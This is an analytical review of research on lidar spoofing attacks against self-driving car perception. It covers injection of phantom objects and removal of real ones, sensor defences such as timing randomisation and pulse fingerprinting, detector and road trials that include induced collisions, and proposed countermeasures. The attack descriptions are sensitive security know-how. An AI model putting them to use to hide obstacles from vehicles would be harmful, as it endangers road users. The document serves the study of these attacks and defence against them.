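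The team proposed two replacements. One compares the shadows in a scan with those the detected objects should cast, and raises an alarm if too much empty space remains unexplained. The other sorts the points by horizontal angle and looks for a gap wider than 1°. The gap check is simpler and takes about 8 milliseconds per scan, but it can't detect injected phantoms or points that have only moved along their beams.

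The team's proposals detect the attack but do not restore the missing points, so the car still has to decide what to do about a sector with no lidar data. A sensor could help by reporting that it has discarded a near return in a given direction, so that the software treats that direction as unknown instead of empty. Tech Briefs described the team's proposals as upgrades that could eliminate the weakness. The team also notified the lidar's manufacturer.

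### Consistency over time

Real objects seldom appear from nowhere, so spoofing can be detected by checking whether objects are consistent over time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes 3D-TC2, which predicts how objects will move and compares the prediction with the detector's boxes. In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) checked the consistency of the lidar points themselves, so that errors in the boxes would not affect the result.

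ADoPT takes the previous ten frames, about one second of data, and estimates where their points should be now. It merges these predicted points with the new frame and clusters the result. A real car's cluster contains both old and new points. ADoPT removes every such cluster. The remaining clusters contain only new points and may be phantoms.

Cho and colleagues tested ADoPT on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings made with a 32-row lidar. ADoPT detected 95.2% of phantom pedestrians of up to 200 points, while 3D-TC2 detected 56.9% at best. CARLO, the occlusion check from 2020, flagged 48% of frames with these phantoms and 47% of normal frames, which is no better than chance. CARLO did much better on KITTI, and the sparser lidar in nuScenes may partly explain the difference.

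| Check | Attack tested | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-Catcher | Phantoms at 5 to 8 m | 94% | 6.9% of real objects |
| ADoPT | Dense phantoms | 95.2% to 98.3% | 4.5% of frames |
| ADoPT | Sparse phantom cars | 85.4% | 9.3% of frames |
| Unexplained shadows | Full removal | 91.2% | 17.5% of normal cases |
| Gap in horizontal angle | Full removal, simulated | 100% | 0.02% of scans |

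At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 4.5% of frames means an alarm about every two seconds, and a rate of 0.02% means one about every eight minutes. Alarms probably come in bunches, because successive frames are alike, but a car still could not brake for every ADoPT alarm. Of these methods, only the gap check has a false-alarm rate that might be tolerable by itself.

ADoPT is also too slow for a moving car. It took 2.1 seconds to process a frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels 29 m in that time. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the original accuracy. The team used different clustering settings for dense and sparse phantoms, but on the road the type of phantom can't be known in advance. ADoPT covers only objects injected into a single frame, and Cho and colleagues left removal attacks to future work.

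## Nine lidars measured in 2024

Almost every spoofing experiment from 2017 to 2023 used the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. It has neither timing randomisation nor pulse fingerprinting, so nobody knew how well these two commonly proposed defences worked against a spoofer. Sato and colleagues, from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan, tested both defences in a study of nine lidars presented at a security conference in early 2024. They also used their measurements to simulate attacks on nine object detectors.

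Three of the sensors were first-generation Velodyne models: the VLP-16, VLP-32c and VLS-128. The other six were new-generation lidars from 2019 to 2021, which put the light detector and its electronics on a single chip. This lowers the cost and allows more elaborate signal processing. Five of the six randomly vary the interval between pulses, and the sixth, Hesai's XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting. The team counted false points on seven of the nine sensors and examined the other two, the VLS-128 and the Leddar Pixell, only in short case studies.

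### A complete phantom on the VLP-16

On the VLP-16, the team injected 6,131 to 6,575 false points per turn indoors and 6,514 to 7,950 outdoors in daylight. The points covered more than 80° of the sensor's rotation. In most of these tests, over 90% of the measurements in that sector were false.

The spoofer stood 2 to 10 m from the lidar, and its effect weakened only slightly with distance. *You Can't See Me* had reported fewer than 1,000 affected points at 10 m by day, and fewer by day than at night. Sato and colleagues attribute that decline to the earlier team's optics, because their own laser was far stronger than sunlight and should not have faded over 10 m. The 200-point limit was also a result of the equipment used, not a limit of the attack itself.

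The team could also choose the shape of the false points, and drew a car, a pedestrian and some text in the point cloud. Nearly all the earlier work had assumed this ability, called chosen-pattern injection. Adv-LiDAR and the occlusion attack both rely on putting false points in a particular arrangement, but neither team had measured how accurately a spoofer could reproduce one.

A real car 6 m away returns roughly 600 points on the VLP-16, so the spoofer could place about ten times as many as needed. An attacker with this much control can copy the points of a real car, and a detector that then reports a car is correctly interpreting false input.

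In their conference talk, Sato and colleagues acknowledged that *PLA-LiDAR*, which appeared at about the same time, had also demonstrated chosen-pattern injection on the VLP-16 and the RS-16. In their own study, it worked only on the VLP-16.

### Why the other sensors prevented it

The VLP-16 fires one laser at a time, but the VLP-32c fires two together. A false pulse enters both receivers on the VLP-32c at the same moment, so the false points always appeared in pairs at equal distances, and the team could not separate them.

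The problem gets worse for the attacker as more lasers fire together. The VLS-128 fires eight at once, and the Ouster OS1-32 fires a whole column of 32, which spans 45° vertically. If a false pulse affected the full column and produced points 8 m away, the points would form a strip about 6 m tall, much taller than a car. Simultaneous firing therefore limits the shapes an attacker can draw, but it doesn't reduce the number of false points.

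Timing randomisation prevents the attacker from predicting when the next measurement will start. Suppose a lidar's firing interval varies evenly over a range of 0.3 µs, as it does on the Livox Horizon. The possible error in distance is

Δ*d* = *c*Δ*t*/2 = (3 × 10⁸ × 0.3 × 10⁻⁶)/2 = 45 m.

If the attacker expects the shortest interval and the lidar uses the longest, the false point lands 45 m nearer than intended, and in the opposite case 45 m further away. If the attacker assumes an interval midway between the two, the error is at most 22.5 m either way. The error differs with each measurement, so the points of a spoofed 4 m car are scattered along tens of metres of road. Some of the attacker's light also arrives before the lidar has fired and produces no point in that measurement.

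Fingerprinting prevents chosen-pattern injection even if the firing times are regular, because the attacker can't tell what code the next echo must carry. Hesai had not published how the XT32's code works, but the team observed that the sensor sends its pulses in pairs and inferred that the gap within each pair is the code. Rapid pulses sent without knowledge of the code sometimes matched it by chance and produced up to 113 false points, but the attacker couldn't choose which measurements were affected.

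The table shows how many false points the team could inject. The team timed its pulses to the firing of the first two sensors. It sent the others rapid, unsynchronised pulses, so their false points did not form a chosen shape.

| Sensor | Protection | False points | Share of measurements in the affected sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 98.5% |
| VLP-32c | Fires 2 lasers together | 9,711 | 82.9% |
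| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | 79.9% |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 19.4% |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | 0.1% |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation, fires 32 together | 28 | 43.8% |

The raw counts do not show which sensors are more secure. The Horizon has the highest count but still prevented chosen-pattern injection. The spoofer reached only the middle of the Helios's unusually tall 70° field of view, which lowered the share. The OS1-32's count is low because its wavelength does not match the spoofer's.

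The assumption behind the 2020 defences CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher fails on the VLP-16, but Sato and colleagues found no other sensor on which an attacker could spoof a complete car. They suggest that designers of software defences focus on newer lidars, which may limit a spoofer more reliably.

### A model of injection

Testing nine detectors with real light at many distances would have taken too long, so the team turned its measurements into a sensor model. For each point *x* of the phantom, the model computes a new position:

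*x*′ = *x* + (δ_rand + δ_inner + δ_inter) · *x*/‖*x*‖, for *x* in *C*ₙ

*C* is the chosen pattern, such as the points of a car, and *C*ₙ is a random selection of *n* of its points. The selection represents fingerprinting, which lets through only the false echoes that happen to match the code. The factor *x*/‖*x*‖ again keeps every point on its beam.

- δ_rand is the error from timing randomisation. The model draws it separately for each point, from a distribution based on the firing intervals that the team measured on each sensor. For the VLP-16 it is zero.
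- δ_inner is the spoofer's inaccuracy within one frame. It also differs from point to point, with a standard deviation of about 10 cm, and makes the phantom's surface rough.
- δ_inter is the spoofer's inaccuracy between frames, with a standard deviation of about 35 cm. The model draws it once per frame and applies it to every point, so the whole phantom moves together.

If a point should appear at 8 m and the three errors are −2.0 m, +0.1 m and −0.3 m, the lidar records it at 5.8 m. All three errors change in the next frame.

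Errors that change from frame to frame could affect a tracker more than a detector. If two successive frames have independent errors of 35 cm, the phantom typically jumps by 35 × √2, or about 50 cm, between them, which a tracker running at 10 frames per second could register as movement at 5 m/s. Sato and colleagues did not run injected objects through a tracker or a planner, so their injection results cover only detection.

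Their distances for timing randomisation also appear to be twice what they should be for all five sensors that use it, seemingly because the light's round-trip path was not halved. For the Horizon, the simulation spreads points by up to 45 m either side of the intended position, while their formula gives 22.5 m from the middle of the range. On the Helios, firing times vary with a standard deviation of 5 ns, which corresponds to 0.75 m, but the simulation uses 1.5 m.

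The mistake probably makes little difference for the Horizon, since an error of 20 m destroys the shape of a car about as well as one of 40 m. It matters more for the Helios, because a car is easier to recognise when its points are displaced by 0.75 m than by 1.5 m. The simulated Helios may therefore appear better protected than the real one.

The model leaves out simultaneous firing. Sato and colleagues give several reasons, including that manufacturers do not document the firing patterns well and that the sensors released after 2019 fire one laser at a time.

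### What the error model changed

The team compared the measured errors with the noise that Hallyburton and colleagues used in their study of camera and lidar fusion. That noise moved points an average of 1 m forward and 1 m upward, and sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The phantom car therefore floated, on average, a metre above the road. At 10 m, raising a point by a metre moves it more than 5° off its beam, and the rows of a VLP-16 are only 2° apart.

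The detectors generally accepted fewer of these phantoms than of those with measured errors. Ignoring the sensor's physics weakened the attack here, even though it permits more changes. An unrealistic perturbation can thus make a detector look more robust than it is, because the detector may be rejecting a scene that no spoofer would produce.

The size of the effect is less clear. Sato and colleagues state that, compared with success rates under their measured errors, rates without any errors differed by 96% on average and rates under the earlier noise differed by 70%. These can't both be percentage-point differences. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a 96-point gap would mean a rate of at most 4% under the measured errors. Rates under the earlier noise were generally even lower, so they couldn't differ from that rate by 70 points.

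The 96% increase and the 70% decrease could be relative differences. If the attack succeeded 50% of the time under the measured errors, the increase would bring it to 98% and the decrease to 15%. But the success rates that the team reports without timing randomisation average about 95% across the nine detectors, so the 96% may be a success rate that the team described as a difference. The evidence supports the direction of the change and the claim that the choice of error model matters a great deal, but 70% is not a reliable estimate of the change's size.

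### Five designs and five sets of training data

For the detector tests, the team placed a computer model of a car in a scene from KITTI and moved the lidar points to the car's surface. They repeated this at 15 distances, the closest bumper to bumper and the farthest with a gap of 14 m. They counted any overlap between a detected box and the phantom car's intended area as a success.

Five of the detectors were all trained on KITTI data but differed in design. PointPillars, SECOND and Part-A² are voxel-based, 3DSSD is point-based, and PV-RCNN is a hybrid. Without timing randomisation, injection succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time. With randomisation, average success rates over the five sensors ranged from 16% for 3DSSD to 34% for SECOND.

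The team then compared five versions of PointPillars, each trained on a different driving dataset. The next table gives the injection success rate against each.

| Simulated sensor | KITTI | Lyft | nuScenes | Waymo | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16, no randomisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Helios | 2% | 100% | 100% | 26% | 48% |
| L515 | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon | 39% | 96% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
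| OS1-32 | 47% | 99% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Pixell | 60% | 96% | 100% | 36% | 1% |
| Average with randomisation | 30% | 90% | 100% | 16% | 10% |

With timing randomisation, the average was 10% for the model that Baidu trained for Apollo and 100% for the model trained on nuScenes. The five designs differed by only 18 percentage points. In these tests, the training data affected the outcome far more than the architecture did. Earlier spoofing researchers had mostly compared architectures.

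The models trained on nuScenes and Lyft detected a car even when the team kept only ten of its points, chosen at random. This sensitivity can explain how they detected phantoms whose points were spread over hundreds of metres. In the simulated Pixell, the errors span about 380 m. A 4 m car occupies about 1% of that, so about 20 points of a 2,000-point phantom would still land within the car's outline, which is enough for a detector that requires only ten.

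The loose criterion probably also contributes. When points are scattered along every beam, a sensitive detector may draw boxes in several places, and one may touch the intended area by chance. The 100% rate shows that the nuScenes model reported something there, but not that it recognised the attacker's car.

The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of the training data. All the tests used a scene from KITTI, so four of the five models were tested on recordings unlike their training data. nuScenes, for example, was recorded with a 32-row lidar, which returns fewer points from each car than KITTI's 64-row sensor. A model trained on such data may learn to accept sparse clusters of points as cars because real cars look that way in its recordings.

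Larger random errors did not consistently give better protection, contrary to the team's statement that more randomness protects better. Against the KITTI-trained PointPillars, the attack's success rate was 2% with the errors of the Helios and 60% with the much larger errors of the Pixell. One possible explanation is that moderate errors smear the phantom until it no longer resembles a car, while very large errors remove most of its points but leave a sparse car shape.

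Fingerprinting did little against injection in the simulation. With *n* = 100, close to the 113 points observed on the XT32, the success rate fell by only 3% on average. The protection became significant when *n* was as low as 10. When the team combined fingerprinting with timing randomisation, the average success rate fell for some detectors and rose for others, including PV-RCNN, where it went from 21% to 41%.

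Setting *n* = 100 helps the attacker. The 113 false points on the XT32 were spread over the whole affected sector, whereas the simulation puts 100 on a single car. At the measured rate of 2.1%, a phantom car with 2,000 points would keep about 42, and a more distant one with 500 points would keep about ten. Fingerprinting might therefore protect better than it does in the simulation, particularly against more distant phantoms.

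### Removal without synchronisation

The removal attack in *You Can't See Me* moves each point to within the lidar's minimum range, where a filter deletes it. Like chosen-pattern injection, it depends on predicting when the lidar will fire. Sato and colleagues could reproduce it on the VLP-16 and VLP-32c but not on any new-generation sensor. The attack also requires a minimum range, which the XT32 doesn't have because it measures distances down to zero.

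The team therefore tried high-frequency removal, which requires no prediction. The spoofer sends pulses more often than the lidar does, so at least one arrives whenever the sensor is waiting for an echo. If this pulse is stronger than the true echo, the lidar uses it to calculate the distance. The result is effectively random because the pulse isn't synchronized with the lidar's firing. A real object's points scatter along their beams, and some fall outside the range that the sensor reports. An attacker can't create a chosen shape this way, but can remove an object by scattering its points until they no longer form its shape. Nonaka and colleagues designed their fingerprinting chip to resist this type of attack.

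High-frequency removal displaced 78% of the points in the affected sector on the VLP-16 and 72% on the VLP-32c, compared with 97% and 83% for the synchronised attack. Most of the points that high-frequency removal left in place were near the edges of the sector, as it displaced almost every point in the middle.

Timing randomisation gave no visible protection at this stage. The Horizon lost 80% of its points and the L515 lost 91%, similar to the losses of sensors without it. The attacker does not try to predict the firing time, so making it unpredictable has no effect. On the L515, the attack removed about 206,000 points, although the team had managed to inject only 321. The likely reason for this gap is that the L515 measures only up to 9 m, so most random distances are too long for it to report, and true points disappear without false ones replacing them.

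The XT32 lost only 113 points, about 2% of those in the affected sector. The sensor rejected most of the false pulses because they did not match its code.

In an outdoor demonstration, an attack made Apollo's PointPillars detector miss five parked cars about 5 m away for ten seconds, or 100 frames. The detector found all five without the attack. The sensor was a first-generation VLP-16, according to a preliminary paper by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) in *WIP*, although Bell, writing for the University of California, presented the demonstration as a way to confuse next-generation lidar. The evidence for new-generation sensors comes from laboratory measurements and simulation. The 100 frames also all show the same scene, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate trials would be.

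Flash lidars, which light up a wide area and receive from all of it at once, may be more vulnerable to relay attacks than scanning lidars. The relay attack of 2015 could only add distant points in the direction of the relay, because a scanning lidar accepts light from a narrow angle. When the team tried a relay on the Leddar Pixell, a flash lidar that accepts light from a much wider angle, an entire row of measurements moved far into the distance, which amounts to a removal attack. They tested no other flash lidar.

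### From missing points to missed cars

To simulate removal, the team measured what percentage of points the attack displaced in each horizontal direction on each lidar. The model moves each point in a scan at random, using the percentage for its direction as the probability. A moved point goes to a random distance along its beam in a high-frequency attack, and to the position of the lidar in the synchronised attack. The model then applies the sensor's own filter, deleting every moved point that is closer than the minimum range or beyond the maximum, so it can reproduce the empty sectors in *You Can't See Me*.

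The model removes each point independently, so the remaining points are spread fairly evenly over the object. If a real attack tends to fail for several neighbouring beams at once, it may leave a recognisable piece of the car, and the model would overestimate the attack's effectiveness. The percentages also come from stationary equipment at short range.

A removal counted as successful if no detected box overlapped the real car at all. On most detectors, the high-frequency attack did about as well as the synchronised one. Compared with the VLP-16, success rates were 35% lower on average for the Helios and 63% lower for the XT32.

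Fingerprinting thus protected much better against removal than against injection, where the reduction was 3%. The difference comes from the number of points each attack needs. If 100 false echoes get past the code, they may be enough to make a sensitive detector report a car, but displacing 100 of the 2,000 points on a real car still leaves 1,900 in the right place.

The attack still succeeded in up to 32% of cases on the XT32 with the Apollo model. Some of these missed detections may have nothing to do with spoofing. In the injection tests, which used the same 15 distances, the Apollo model detected a complete phantom car only 88% of the time, so it would presumably miss some real cars even without an attack.

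For removal attacks, the ranking of the training sets was roughly reversed. The Waymo and Apollo models, which had been good at rejecting phantoms, lost real cars more easily. The nuScenes and Lyft models accepted almost any phantom, but it was hard to make them miss a real car. A detector that reports a car from ten points will find a real car when only ten of its points survive, but it will also report a car where there are ten false points. Sun and colleagues found the same trade-off when they retrained detectors in 2020. Testing only injection can therefore give a high robustness score to a detector that is dangerous under a removal attack.

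### Simulated collisions

Because a tracker can keep following an object through a few missed detections, the team also ran Apollo's complete driving software in the LGSVL simulator. A car drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary saloon car that started 200 m away. The simulated removal began when the moving car came within a set distance of the saloon. The team ran each condition ten times, shifting both vehicles' starting positions by up to a metre. Without an attack, the car always stopped in time.

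| Attack and sensor | 10 m | 15 m | 16 m | 17 m | 18 m | 19 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised, VLP-16 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High-frequency, VLP-16 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High-frequency, VLP-32c | 1 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High-frequency, Helios | 0 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High-frequency, XT32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are collisions out of ten, and the distances show where the attack began. With the Helios, the car crashed every time the attack started 17 m or more from the obstacle. It never crashed with the XT32.

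Braking distance explains most of the pattern. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 11.1²/(2 × 6), or about 10 m, to stop. When the attack began 10 m from the obstacle, the software had already detected the saloon and had presumably started braking. When it began at 17 m, the software stopped detecting the saloon about 1.5 seconds before the car would have reached it at 40 km/h.

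The synchronised and high-frequency attacks differed clearly in the point counts but hardly at all here. The random points left over from the high-frequency attack were rarely enough to help the car. In one run with the Helios, the detector briefly found the saloon again shortly before the collision, then lost it.

Ten runs per condition are too few to distinguish a count of 5 from a count of 8. The result for the XT32 is firmer because there were no collisions in 70 runs under attack. Sato and colleagues suggest that the detector missed the saloon too rarely to defeat the tracker. However, all 70 runs used the same road, speed and target, and the team assumed that the spoofer's aim never slipped. They did not test a moving vehicle.

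### Ranking the defences

Sato and colleagues rated the three sensor features for their protection and their costs.

| Feature | Against injection | Against removal | Eye-safety risk | Added delay | Loss of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing randomisation | High | High | None | Low | None |
| Fingerprinting | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Simultaneous firing | Low | None | Low | Low | Low |

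They strongly recommend timing randomisation for future lidars, because it protects against both kinds of attack with almost no drawbacks. The drawbacks listed for fingerprinting in the table come mostly from using a stronger code, which would need more pulses and so reduce the lidar's range.

The recommendation is well founded for injection. Timing randomisation prevents an attacker from drawing a chosen shape, and it greatly reduced accepted phantoms for most of the detectors. The high rating for removal is harder to defend. Randomisation blocks the synchronised attack, but the team's high-frequency attack avoids it, and the simulated car with a Helios crashed as reliably as the cars without randomisation. The 35% reduction in missed detections came from comparing the Helios with the VLP-16, which differ in many other ways, including the number of rows. A fair test would switch randomisation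 on and off on the same sensor.

They also suggest making the random variation as large as possible, with a standard deviation of at least 0.75, but give no unit. If the unit is metres, this is exactly the value their formula gives for the Helios. It seems an odd minimum, since the smallest variation they tested on the detectors in simulation was 1.5 m, twice that value.

Fingerprinting was the only feature that stopped high-frequency removal in 2024, but Sato and colleagues removed at least 96% of the points in the attacked area from fingerprinted sensors in their 2025 study.

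As a software defence against high-frequency removal, the team proposed looking for the region of points at random distances that the attack leaves in a scan. Such regions rarely occur in ordinary scans, so they should be easy to recognise. The team did not build this detector. Like the gap check for complete removals, it would detect the attack without restoring the missing points.

Before publishing, the team informed seven lidar suppliers and three companies that develop self-driving cars. By the time of the talk, five of the ten were investigating the report.

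## Road trials with moving vehicles in 2025

Before 2025, there was reason to doubt that lidar spoofing endangered traffic. Nobody had published a hardware test from more than 15 m away, and most of the lidars tested were stationary. The car in *You Can't See Me* approached at 5 km/h. In *PLA-LiDAR*, which had the longest range, the spoofer travelled alongside its target, so the two hardly moved relative to each other. A lidar is a small target, and an aiming error that makes no difference at 5 m can cause the spoofer to miss completely at 100 m. Nobody had attacked a vehicle that was driving itself either, so claims about crashes were based on simulations.

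Sato and colleagues answered the objection with road trials presented in February 2025. Their main results are a vehicle speed of 60 km/h, a range of 110 m, a success rate of at least 96% and a crash, but these come from separate experiments. A person drove the vehicle in the 60 km/h trials, while the crash involved a self-driving vehicle with a different lidar, travelling at no more than 5 km/h.

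### Hiding a pedestrian at 60 km/h

In the high-speed removal trials, a licensed driver drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar along a private road, towards a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane. The spoofer was at the roadside, 10 m beyond the pedestrian. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and ran an object detector on the recorded point clouds.

The attack began when the car was about 110 m from the spoofer. The team measured its success only from 70 m before the pedestrian, where the car reached its test speed, so the trials give no success rate at 110 m.

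Sato and colleagues paired the Livox Horizon, a lidar with timing randomisation, with the manufacturer's own detector. They paired Hesai's AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, with Apollo's PointPillars. Fingerprinting had resisted spoofing in 2024, but in 2025 they overcame it on the sensors they tested. The table shows how often each detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
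|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The 96% in the headline is the Horizon's figure for 20 to 30 m. It matters because Sato and colleagues take 20 m as the braking distance at 60 km/h, from a table published by the Queensland government. Rearranging the braking formula gives the deceleration this implies:

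*a* = *v*²/(2*d*) = 16.7²/(2 × 20) ≈ 7 m/s².

To stop from 60 km/h within 20 m, a car must decelerate at about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, which is hard braking on a dry road. This assumes that it starts braking immediately. If a pedestrian in the lane reappears in the data at 20 m and the tracker needs three frames to confirm the detection, at ten frames a second the car travels 5 m before it starts to brake. It then reaches the pedestrian at about 30 km/h.

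The 96% is based on very little data. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds, so if the Horizon ran at ten frames a second, it captured six frames per run, or 24 over four runs. The detector would then have missed the pedestrian in 23 frames and found them in one. The figures for longer distances are more convincing taken together, because the detector missed the pedestrian in every frame from 70 m down to 30 m. The car takes about 2.4 seconds to cover that distance, and a tracker would have had no detections of the pedestrian to use during that time.

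Higher speeds did not weaken the attack. Between 20 and 30 m, the Horizon's detector missed the pedestrian in 96% to 100% of frames at all six speeds. At closer range, the attack worked better at 50 and 60 km/h than at 10 km/h, though there are also fewer frames to count at higher speeds. The part of the objection about aiming at a fast, distant target therefore no longer holds, at least on a straight and level road.

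Keio University's *走行中の自動運転センサーを長距離から無効化できることを発見* (2025), the longer Japanese press release, says the attack erased 96% of the pedestrian's lidar points on average between 110 m and 20 m. In the paper, 96% is the share of frames in which the detector failed, and the attack removed 97% to 100% of the points from 70 m to 20 m. The two measures are close here but can diverge, because the team found that the detector failed reliably only after the attack removed roughly 95% of the points.

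### The fingerprinted sensor on the road

The AT128 results are harder to interpret. Beyond 50 m, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it. At 20 to 30 m, however, it missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The attack success rates at the other five speeds were between 40% and 50%, no higher than the 51% without an attack. If "success" means that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack had no visible effect at this distance.

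Below 10 m, the detector apparently did better under attack than without it. There is no obvious physical reason for this. The result may be due to the small number of frames, or the team may have counted success differently. PointPillars was also a poor choice for measuring the effect because it detected the pedestrian so unreliably even without the attack.

Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at short range mainly to occasional failures of their own equipment, so it would be rash to credit the AT128's fingerprinting for it. But the strong result from the Horizon does not apply to a fingerprinted sensor at the braking distance. Readers of the paper's abstract could assume that it does, because the abstract describes the attack on fingerprinting just before it gives the 96% figure.

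The other evidence against fingerprinting comes from stationary tests. Indoors, the team removed 96% of the points in a 20° sector on Hesai's XT32 and all of them on the AT128. In a 60° sector, they removed 38% on the XT32 and 90% on the AT128. Outdoors, Apollo's detector missed a car 12 m from an XT32 in 98% of cases over 15 seconds. Fingerprinting on a third sensor, the Livox Mid-360, gave no protection even against the team's 2024 attack. The strength of fingerprinting evidently varies widely between products.

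### A false wall at speed

For the injection trials, the team switched to the Velodyne VLP-32c, a first-generation sensor that fires predictably. They used a synchronised attack, which timing randomisation would have prevented. With the vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, the spoofer placed a false wall at a fixed position on the road ahead.

| Distance to false wall | Average points injected |
|---|---|
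| 50–60 m | 248 |
| 40–50 m | 623 |
| 30–40 m | 897 |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 |
| 10–20 m | 676 |
| 0–10 m | 410 |

The figure of "at least 1,000 points" in the paper's summary applies only at 20 to 30 m. At that range, the points covered about 10° of the view, or about 4.5 m at a distance of 25 m, which is enough to fill a traffic lane. The VLP-32c fires two lasers together, which prevented the team from drawing a chosen shape in 2024. This matters less for a fake wall, which doesn't need a particular shape.

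Sato and colleagues argue that a car meeting this wall 20 m ahead would have to brake hard. That is true if the car's software does not respond to the wall until then, but the wall already had 248 points at 50 to 60 m, and a car that reacted at 55 m could stop with a fairly gentle deceleration of 2.5 m/s². The researchers counted points but did not run a detector or a planner, so the trial can't show when a car would react.

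### A self-driving vehicle at walking pace

The self-driving vehicle was a PIXKIT, a development platform for autonomous vehicles, fitted with a VLP-32c lidar. It ran Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The team tested it at night on a closed private road.

In the removal test, the vehicle accelerated to at most 5 km/h towards an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. Without the attack, it stopped 7 m short. Under attack, it failed to detect the dummy and drove into it. In the injection test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The team limited the removal test to 5 km/h to avoid damage, and the road allowed no more than 15 km/h.

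This was the first time anyone had shown the whole chain, from outside light to a collision, on a real vehicle. The low speed makes the vehicle easier to follow, but the attack has to keep working almost until contact, because a vehicle at 5 km/h can stop within about 15 cm when braking at 7 m/s². At 60 km/h, the attack can stop working 20 m before contact and still cause a crash.

The detector was a clustering program with no neural network, an unusual choice for a paper about modern self-driving cars. It groups neighbouring points into objects, so it has nothing to group once the points are gone. The crash therefore does not show how a trained detector handles the few points that survive an attack. Sato and colleagues also report the crash and the stop as single outcomes, without a success rate.

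### From the test road to a robotaxi

Sato and colleagues consider a crash at high speed "very likely" to be feasible. They infer this from two sets of results, one showing that a detector misses the pedestrian at 60 km/h and the other that a vehicle that misses an obstacle drives into it. The inference is fair for a car that depends on a single lidar of a tested model, but a commercial robotaxi differs from that car in several ways that the trials did not cover.

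A company such as Waymo may use lidar of its own design, with filters, pulse codes and error checks that nobody outside the company has examined. The difference between the XT32 and the Mid-360 is a good reason not to guess how such a sensor would perform. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that these companies may have their own countermeasures.

The car also has several lidars, while the spoofer in these trials could follow only one. The team doubts that the extra lidars would protect the car for long, partly because makers avoid pointing two lidars at the same area, where they might interfere with each other. If no two lidars cover the same area, losing one could leave a sector uncovered. The argument depends on how each car's lidars are arranged, and the team did not test a car with more than one.

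The larger uncertainty is how cameras and radar would affect the outcome. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, a removal attack can lead to a collision only if lidar dominates the sensor fusion and the attack persists while the car is close to the object. The first condition is plausible, because earlier simulations had shown that some fusion designs discard a pedestrian whom only the camera detects. But Sato and colleagues overstate the case when they cite the Autoware crash as evidence that highly automated vehicles rely heavily on lidar, because they had set up that vehicle to find obstacles with a lidar clustering program.

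Other members of the group are more cautious. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025) write in *Poster*, a short conference paper on attacks against sensor fusion, that nobody has thoroughly validated fusion as a defence in practical driving systems. They began to look for fusion's weaknesses in a simulator, using a newer version of Autoware.

### Countermeasures

The paper discusses defences but does not test any. Its first recommendation largely repeats the team's 2024 advice to use new-generation lidars with as much timing randomisation and as strong a fingerprint as possible. The trials support this advice for injection attacks, since the false wall needed a predictable sensor. They support it less for removal attacks, because the best removal result was against a lidar with timing randomisation.

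The second recommendation, an availability check, seems more useful. The software would monitor whether the lidar is still delivering meaningful data and respond if it is not. To recognise the scattered distances that these removal attacks leave, Sato and colleagues suggest measuring their entropy, a measure of disorder that engineers have used to detect radar jamming. A simple version sorts the points in a small patch of the scan into distance bands and computes

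*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of points in band *i*. If 16 neighbouring beams all hit the back of a van, every point falls into one band and *H* is 0. If an attack scatters them over 16 different bands, *H* is 4. A hedge or a wire fence would fall somewhere between, so the threshold would need testing on ordinary roads. The check also needs some scattered points to examine, and would have to treat an empty patch separately.

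The car then has to respond safely, which Sato and colleagues call an open problem. They suggest slowing down, as drivers do when they can't see well, and their data support this. At 30 km/h, the braking distance at 7 m/s² is only 5 m, and between 10 and 20 m the Horizon's detector found the pedestrian in 22% of frames despite the attack. A car at that speed would detect the pedestrian two or three times in those 10 m, which might be enough for it to brake in time. However, an attacker could still obstruct traffic by making cars slow down.

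*From Lab to Road*, by Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, is a follow-up to the road trials. It appeared in the IEEE Sensors Journal in July 2025 and covers both carrying out the attacks and detecting them. *D-SLAMSpoof* proposes checking positioning software against the vehicle's motion sensors, which outside light cannot affect.

### Manufacturers and the public record

Before publishing, Sato and colleagues informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies that develop self-driving cars. One carmaker asked them to wait longer so it could investigate. Keio University's *Discovery of a Method to Disable Autonomous Driving Sensors* (2025) says the team held back the findings for a period to allow for countermeasures. The researchers don't name the companies or describe any resulting fix. No manufacturer seems to have replied publicly, though a supplier could have changed its sensors without announcing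 it.

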